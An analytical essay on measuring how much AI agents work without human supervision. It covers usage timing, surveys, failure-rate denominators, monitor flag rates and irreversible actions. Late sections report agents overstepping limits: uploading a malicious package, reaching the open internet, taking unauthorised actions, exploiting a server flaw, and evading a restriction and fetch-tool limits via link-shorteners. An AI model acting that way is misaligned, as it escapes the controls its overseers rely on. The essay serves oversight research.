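Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. But a reader who replied to Kharazian's newsletter pointed out that an agent that closed every support ticket by itself would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because customers send most of their requests on weekdays.

The same applies to invoices, job applications and software faults that appear when a system is busy. Companies may also schedule automated reports for weekday mornings, when someone will read them. In each case the pattern reflects when the work arrives, whether a person or an agent does it. Even weekend use wouldn't prove autonomy, because some employees work weekends too.

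The reader suggested recording who initiated each run and who acted on its output. Those records would distinguish a refund that an agent issued by itself from one that it proposed and an employee approved. It would also help to know what happened in between, such as whether anyone had the chance to stop the agent before its action took effect. Hourly usage data would be an easier but partial test. It would show whether a company's agents run outside office hours, such as through every Tuesday night, which weekly totals would hide.

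Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, reports in Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours* that automations now start more sessions of Inspect, Ramp's internal agent, than people do. Some automations run at a set time of day, and others start when another system sends a signal.

Inspect can use Ramp's code, chat and error-tracking systems. A related agent, On-call Assistant, has investigated every incident assigned to the company's engineers since about March, without anyone having to start it. It posts its diagnosis in a chat channel and can propose a code change. The engineers handling the incident are closely involved from then on, discussing it with the agent.

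Ramp's experience doesn't contradict its spending data, because those data cover many other businesses. Sessions are a poor measure of volume, since a brief scheduled check counts the same as a long programming job. The interview also appears on the website of a company that sells Ramp its models. Still, Ramp is a clear case of a business outside the AI industry where machines start most of one agent's sessions. Many of the triggers, such as support tickets, probably occur mostly during the working week.

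### How many steps agents take before a person intervenes

The most detailed evidence on how businesses limit their agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. For the main results, they kept only the 86 survey responses describing a system in production or in a pilot.

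Of these deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% could easily be off by 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. Respondents were recruited through AI agent events, an online course and professional networks, so companies with little interest in agents are probably underrepresented.

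Ten steps is less restrictive than it sounds, since a Claude Code prompt also leads to around ten actions on average. The bigger difference is who decides the steps. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the builders set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the overall plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

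Builders kept their agents simple mainly to make them reliable. An agent that plans its own work may take different steps each time, which makes failures harder to predict and trace. Longer jobs are also more likely to fail, even when errors are rare. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and one mistake spoils the result, a 10-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step job 36%.

Newer models didn't always help. Several teams had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behavior, and an upgrade could break a working agent, so some kept old models running alongside the new ones.

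Agents with tight limits on their steps could still do a lot of work unattended. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work while their users did something else, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. For example, a clinician might find a night's worth of insurance paperwork ready in the morning, with each case still awaiting a decision.

The study is also old for this field. Teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and agents can now complete far longer tasks. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates, and are now auditing deployed systems directly. I expect the share of agents stopping within ten steps to be lower today, but by less than the improvement in models might suggest, because checking the work of better models still takes effort.

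Another survey from late 2025 seems to show much more autonomy. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders (*How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% used agents for workflows with several stages, and 16% for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end.

The two surveys are compatible because a workflow can have five stages with a person checking each one, and an end-to-end process can include several approvals. A company also counts as a user even if only one team is active. Months later, in June 2026, only 17.3% of organisational users in OpenAI's data had opened Codex.

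### What 58 companies automated

More recently, Anthropic held 66 interviews for *Working with AI* at 58 of its enterprise customers in the United States, including hedge funds, law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and publishers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their range and don't present them as representative. All the companies used Claude, so the sample excludes firms that had rejected it or never tried it.

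Only two of the 58 companies had eliminated positions entirely through automation and laid people off, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Nine had cut outsourced work in areas such as software development, customer service and legal services, and two-thirds were hiring less because of AI.

These figures count jobs and contracts, so they only indirectly measure how much work agents do alone. A company may automate a whole task that takes up a tenth of someone's week and keep the employee. It may also cut outsourcing because its own staff now do the work faster with AI, while still reviewing all of it. Agents may be most likely to take over outsourced work completely, because a contract already defines what the contractor must deliver, but the counts don't establish that they have done so.

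AI can now write first drafts of some legal documents, which used to be junior lawyers' work. Some law firms have a junior and a senior lawyer review the AI's draft together, so that the juniors still learn to judge what is wrong with it.

In other companies, employees automated tasks without a plan from management. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant built a program to monitor filtration rates. Neither was a programmer, and both learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. People in that position can check whether a program gives sensible readings, but they can't meaningfully review its code, so asking them to approve each command would add little protection.

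Managers may not know about all such automation. Huxiu describes an executive whose staff were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. If this is common, interviews with managers understate how much work employees have handed over to AI.

### Why software dominates agent activity

Agents are far more active in software than in any other field. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls it studied on its public API. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

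The share of tool calls can differ from the share of jobs, however. If each coding job took 40 calls and every other job took five, coding would account for half of the calls but only about one in nine jobs. The figure is better evidence of where agents take the most actions than of how many businesses use them for each purpose.

Deployed systems are spread across industries much more broadly than tool calls are. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 48% of agents served the technology sector, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some agents counted in more than one category. A bank's lightly used agent counts as much as a software company's busy one, which helps explain how finance can account for so many systems and so few tool calls.

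Agent use grew first in software, partly because programmers built the tools and tried them on their own work. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it, compare it with the old version and test it before release. Anthropic argues that this makes agents easier to trust in software, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the result can take as much expertise as producing it.

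Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to write a contract and two hours to check one that an agent has drafted. If one draft in three is so poor that the lawyer has to start again, the average contract takes two hours of checking plus one hour of rewriting, so the agent saves no time. If a programmer's agent fails equally often on three-hour jobs, but testing its work takes only five minutes of the programmer's attention, the programmer spends an average of an hour and five minutes on each job.

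A better model would help the lawyer, but only to a limited extent. Even if it never failed, each contract would still take two hours unless the lawyer checked less carefully. The large savings therefore come from reducing review, which is also what creates the risk.

Mistakes outside software can also take longer to notice. The team behind the insurance agent learned of some errors only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. At one of Anthropic's customers, a chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions, a problem that an automatic test could miss even if it confirmed the arithmetic was right.

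Businesses do give agents a lot of freedom in some other tasks, especially when little is at stake. On a ten-point scale, Claude rated API calls that sent meeting reminders at 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The ratings aren't always convincing, though, as autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk.

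### Rules for granting autonomy

The insurance team uses a second model to score its confidence in each of the agent's answers, so that experts don't have to check every case. Experts check the low-scoring cases and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. A team whose agent handles settings for live computer systems does the same.

How much supervision this provides depends on where the team sets the threshold. Suppose the second model sends 200 of 1,000 cases to experts, who also check a random 5% of the 800 high-scoring answers that remain. People then see 240 cases and the other 760 go through unchecked, yet a company could accurately describe this as human oversight. If 2% of the 800 answers are wrong, the random sample will catch about one of the 16 errors. The sample is mainly useful for showing when the error rate is rising.

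Ramp relies more on limiting what its agents can reach. Its engineers give an agent only the access a job requires, such as a key that lets it read a database but not change it. Sengottuvelu also looks for jobs where the worst outcome is minor and known in advance. In one trial, Claude Fable wrote a large piece of code for Ramp's testing system, and Sengottuvelu deliberately didn't read it. Ramp ran the new code alongside the existing code for a few weeks, without relying on its results, and compared the two. This works well when a trusted version already exists, which is less common for legal advice or medical decisions.

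AT&T reportedly gives an agent workflow more autonomy only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s in percent. Another reader of Kharazian's newsletter, citing the company, described this rule and wrote that all of AT&T's nearly 500 workflows in production began under human oversight. The reader suggested that such a rule could explain the weekday pattern in Ramp's data, because a company can add supervised agents faster than it clears them to work alone.

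That is plausible, although an agent with permission to work alone may still be busiest on weekdays. An accuracy threshold of 97% also allows 30 mistakes a day in a workflow that handles 1,000 cases. The harm from those mistakes varies, since wrongly cancelling an account is much worse than giving the wrong opening hours.

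## What the usage figures imply for exposure

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which a failure could occur, counted in cases, actions, turns or hours. A workflow that makes 30 mistakes a day on 1,000 cases would make 300 on 10,000 if its accuracy stayed the same. Exposure has clearly grown fast, but the published figures allow only a rough estimate of how fast, and almost no estimate of how many failures have come with that growth.

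### Doubling times

Companies report growth over periods of different lengths, so it helps to convert each figure to a doubling time. If something grows at a steady rate by a factor of *g* over a period *T*, then

*doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Fivefold growth in five months gives 5 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 2.2 months. The table applies the formula to the Codex figures from Johnston and colleagues:

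| Measure | Period in 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | January 1 to June 1 | fivefold | 2.2 months |
| Daily agent-hours, 99th percentile, OpenAI staff | April 7 to June 11 | 88% | 71 days |
| The same, individual users | April 7 to June 11 | 50% | 111 days |
| The same, organisational users | April 7 to June 11 | 25% | 202 days |

If exposure doubles every 71 days, agents' failure rate has to halve every 71 days just to keep the number of failures constant.

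These figures cover a few months and make poor forecasts. Codex had about 5 million weekly users at the start of June. If that number kept growing fivefold every five months, it would pass 11 billion two years later, more than the number of people alive.

Projections can fail within months. If the longest Claude Code turns had kept growing as fast as they did in autumn 2025, they would have lasted about 58 minutes by mid-February 2026. Instead, they had shortened to about 42 minutes.

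Short periods also make the result sensitive to the starting point. If OpenAI's April figure was 10% below the underlying trend, the true growth was 69% instead of 88%, and the doubling time 86 days instead of 71.

### Why the growth rates can't be multiplied

Unsupervised agent-hours are the product of users, hours per user and the unsupervised share. Codex users grew fivefold and agent-hours at OpenAI grew by 88%, which would imply 9.4-fold growth in total hours if the two rates could be combined.

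Multiplying the two figures would be wrong even if both were exact. The formula works only if every factor describes the same people over the same period, and if hours per user is an average across all of them. The 88% describes the heaviest users at one company over two months, whereas the fivefold growth covers all users over five months.

New users also usually run agents less. Suppose 100 people each run agents for 10 hours a week. Then 400 newcomers join who each run them for two hours, while the original users increase their time by 88%, to 18.8 hours. Total weekly use rises from 1,000 hours to 2,680, a 2.7-fold increase. Multiplying the fivefold growth in users by the 88% increase in hours would wrongly give 9.4-fold.

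Growth at the top can overstate or understate growth overall. It greatly overstates growth in the typical Claude Code turn. At OpenAI, lighter users' hours grew by a larger percentage than the heaviest users' 88%, so the average probably grew by more than 88%.

Some of the measures also overlap. If users grow fivefold and total tokens grow fifteenfold, tokens per user have tripled. Multiplying five by fifteen to get 75 would count the new users twice. Adding up providers' figures can also double-count, because one programmer may use both Codex and Claude Code, and a request sent to Claude through OpenRouter probably appears in both Anthropic's and OpenRouter's records.

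Even without a reliable total, the formula is useful for testing claims about supervision. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Agents work 1,000 hours a week, 40% of them without step-by-step approval. Agent-hours then grow tenfold while the unsupervised share falls to 30%:

| | Agent-hours per week | Unsupervised share | Unsupervised hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
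| After | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |

Unsupervised hours grow 7.5-fold, from 400 to 3,000, even though the company could truthfully say that people supervise a larger share of its agents' work. To keep unsupervised hours at 400, the unsupervised share would have to fall to 4%. Even the assumed fall to 30% is optimistic, because the actual unsupervised share in Claude Code has probably risen since auto mode became the default.

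### Failures per action, turn, hour and task

A failure rate needs a denominator, and the choice can determine whether agents seem to be getting safer. If each action has a chance *p* of failing and failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in a run of *n* actions is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.1%, a run of 20 actions has a 2% chance of at least one failure, and a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance. The longer run is nine times as likely to include a failure, even though the agent is equally reliable at each step.

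Accounting for speed and finished work changes the comparison again. Suppose the older agent takes 10 minutes for 20 actions and needs 15 such runs, with user corrections in between, to finish a job, while a newer agent finishes the same job in one 50-minute run of 200 actions.

| Measure | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 actions | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with at least one failure | 2% | 18% |
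| Failures per 100 agent-hours | 12 | 24 |
| Finished jobs with at least one failure | 26% | 18% |

The newer agent fails as often as the older one per action, much more often per run, twice as often per hour and less often per finished job. All four comparisons are correct, but the rate per finished job is the most useful for deciding which agent to use. A company can estimate how many failures it will have in total by multiplying any of the other three rates by the matching count of actions, runs or hours.

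It is convenient to assume that an agent's errors are independent, but they often aren't. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a model that uploaded a malicious software package as part of its assigned task. The model had concluded that the consequences weren't real, and it held to this despite evidence to the contrary. Once a model makes a mistake like that, many of its later actions are likely to be wrong too.

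At an average failure rate of 0.1% per action, a 200-action run has an 18% chance of at least one failure if failures are independent. If failures come in bursts of ten, the same average rate gives the run only a 2% chance of a burst, but each burst is much worse than a single failure. The risk per action may also rise during a run, as the agent reaches harder steps and the user stops watching. If the risk is 0.1% for the first 100 actions and 0.3% for the next 100, the chance of at least one failure is 33%. Agents that share a model and a set of instructions can also all make the same mistake on the same day, so a thousand of their runs may provide much less evidence about reliability than a thousand independent runs would.

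Real logs add a further difficulty, because even the number of actions depends on what one counts. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of a single researcher's agents, reports the same deployment from February to May in several units. If there had been ten failures in that time, the rate could have been any of these:

| Unit | Total | Ten failures would mean one per |
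|---|---|---|
| Messages in the user's role | 8,059 | 806 messages |
| Tool calls | 2,385 | 239 calls |
| Tool results | 18,596 | 1,860 results |
| Active hours, counting gaps of up to 30 minutes | 579.7 | 58 hours |
| Active hours, counting gaps of up to 60 minutes | 674.1 | 67 hours |

A tool call normally produces one result, but the logs contain nearly eight times as many results as calls. The software probably recorded the two differently. Someone comparing failures "per action" across two companies could therefore find a nearly eightfold difference that comes only from record-keeping.

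About 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, so the agent had little chance to damage anything in them. Including these turns makes the failure rate per turn look lower.

### A billion actions and 20,000 flags

Anthropic reported that agents inside the company took more than a billion actions in August 2026, and that automatic monitors flagged less than 0.002% of them as suspected problems.

If under 0.002% of one billion actions were flagged, that is fewer than 20,000. The total was over a billion, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher. At 1.4 billion actions, for example, it would be 28,000.

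According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, the monitors covered 100% of agents' actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Park describes the 0.002% as the share of actions blocked. If the billion actions all took place in August, people reviewed roughly 220 cases that month. That would be about one in 90 of the close to 20,000 flags, so automatic systems must have handled nearly all the rest.

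A flag means that a monitor rated an action suspicious enough to stop or escalate. The action may still be harmless, and monitors can miss harmful ones. Suppose there were 20,000 flags and one in ten, or 2,000, was a real problem. If the monitors catch 80% of real problems, there were 2,500 in total and they missed 500. If they catch only 10%, there were 20,000 real problems and they missed 18,000. The published percentage would be the same in both cases.

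The figure is good evidence that monitors rarely interrupt Anthropic's agents, but weak evidence about how often the agents misbehave. Park suggests that outsiders would also need the monitors' detection rate on known kinds of misbehaviour, and tests by independent teams that try to get past the monitors, to check the figure.

A fall in the flag rate would be just as ambiguous, because either the agents or the monitors could have changed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and finds that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. If that continues, flags per billion actions could fall while the number of problems rises.

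### From flags to incidents

Anthropic's search for past incidents illustrates how few flags can turn out to be incidents. The Next Web reports that the company scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found four cases of models reaching the open internet. That is one case for every 2.3 million flags. Anthropic also took until August to find an incident from January.

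The search flagged 1.9% of transcripts, nearly 1,000 times the 0.002% ceiling for actions. The gap doesn't measure relative danger, because a transcript can contain hundreds of actions, and many false alarms are acceptable in a first pass through old records but not in a monitor that blocks work in progress.

An earlier Anthropic review, reported on July 30, found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one per 47,000. That is about 2,500 times the rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts, or one per 120 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the three incidents the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for evaluation, and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. These conditions are far from ordinary use, so neither rate is a good guide to the risk from a customer's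 coding agent.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asks which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Without the answers, nobody outside the company can tell what population the rate of one in 47,000 applies to.

The incident rate also depends on what counts as an incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported one incident in its own testing in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. This is one failure if counted by run but several if counted by action, so the rate's numerator and denominator have to use the same unit.

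### Irreversible actions

Exposure matters most where nobody can undo a mistake. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample.

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an average run of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones. But few runs are likely to be close to that average. A customer service agent may send an email every few calls, while a coding agent may edit files all day and make only changes a programmer could reverse. Anthropic's staff also use agents for different work from its API customers, so the 0.8% is not a sound basis for estimating how many of the billion actions inside the company were irreversible.

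Some of the "irreversible" actions may also have been part of tests, with no effect outside a simulation.

An irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, usually does no harm. A reversible one can still be costly. If an agent takes down a shop's website for an hour, an engineer can restore the site but not the lost sales. But the distinction affects which safeguards are useful, because a monitor that checks the logs an hour later can't stop an email from being sent. Anthropic also assesses catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

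The share of actions that are both irreversible and unsupervised would matter most, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages. At most 73% of the API calls had a person involved, so at least 27% did not. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, about 0.2% of all actions, or 2,160 in every million, would be both irreversible and unsupervised. The actual number could be anywhere from zero per million, if people supervise every irreversible action, to 8,000, if they supervise none. Anthropic classified both properties for the same calls, so it could calculate the overlap from data it already has.

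### The data a proper estimate would need

An estimate of exposure for one product would start with the number of sessions under each approval setting, the average number of actions in them and the share of those actions that are irreversible. The invented figures below are for 1,000 sessions:

| Approval setting | Sessions | Actions per session | Total actions | Irreversible share | Irreversible actions |
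|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves | 600 | 15 | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| A model reviews | 300 | 60 | 18,000 | 0.5% | 90 |
| No checks | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |

Sessions with no checks are only 10% of the total, but they account for 43% of the actions and 36% of the irreversible ones.

Anthropic has published parts of such a table for Claude Code, including the share of sessions that started in bypass mode and the average number of actions per prompt. It hasn't published the number of actions by mode, and its estimate of irreversible actions covers only the API. It could complete the table for Claude Code first, because it can follow whole sessions there. Its figure of 20 hours a week per Claude Code user is an average across users, as the formula requires, but it measures the time people spend using the tool, which may differ from the time agents spend working.

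The table would also need a count of incidents from the same sessions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, all with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
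- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Each kind of behaviour needs its own denominator. An agent without a fetch tool can't evade the tool's limits, so the denominator for evasion is the number of runs in which an agent had the tool and ran into its limits. Dividing by all runs would understate how often agents evade the limits when they have the opportunity.

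Serious incidents are too rare for small samples to estimate their rate reliably. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million sessions would include about 3,000 incidents.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, and details of incidents can expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, with the data possibly published as industry-wide totals. The measures they suggest for it include incidents in which an AI system subverts its developers' intentions and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. They consider AI systems' permissions one of the easier things for companies to start tracking. Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked would take the most effort,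 but without them a company can't tell how many failures its reviewers and monitors missed.
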